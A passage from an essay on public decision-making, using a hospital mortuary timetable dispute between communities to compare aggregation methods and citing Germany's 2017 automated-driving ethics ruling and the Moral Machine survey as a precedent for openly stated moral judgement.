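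If the mortuary can run only one timetable, the communities could still compromise by bargaining over the share of days with prompt release. The result would still depend on the method, because the share would vary with the fallback.

The last option is for the board to decide on moral or political grounds and say so. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving did this in 2017, when it ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features, although the Moral Machine's visitors strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who depart from public opinion on this will have to explain why and should expect a backlash, but they do not claim that policymakers must follow it.

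The hospital board could likewise adopt rule X because most of its members believe that a late burial is morally worse than a shortened vigil. It should publish that reason next to the table of results. C's elders could then challenge the judgement, which would be hard if the board had chosen range normalization to get the answer it wanted.
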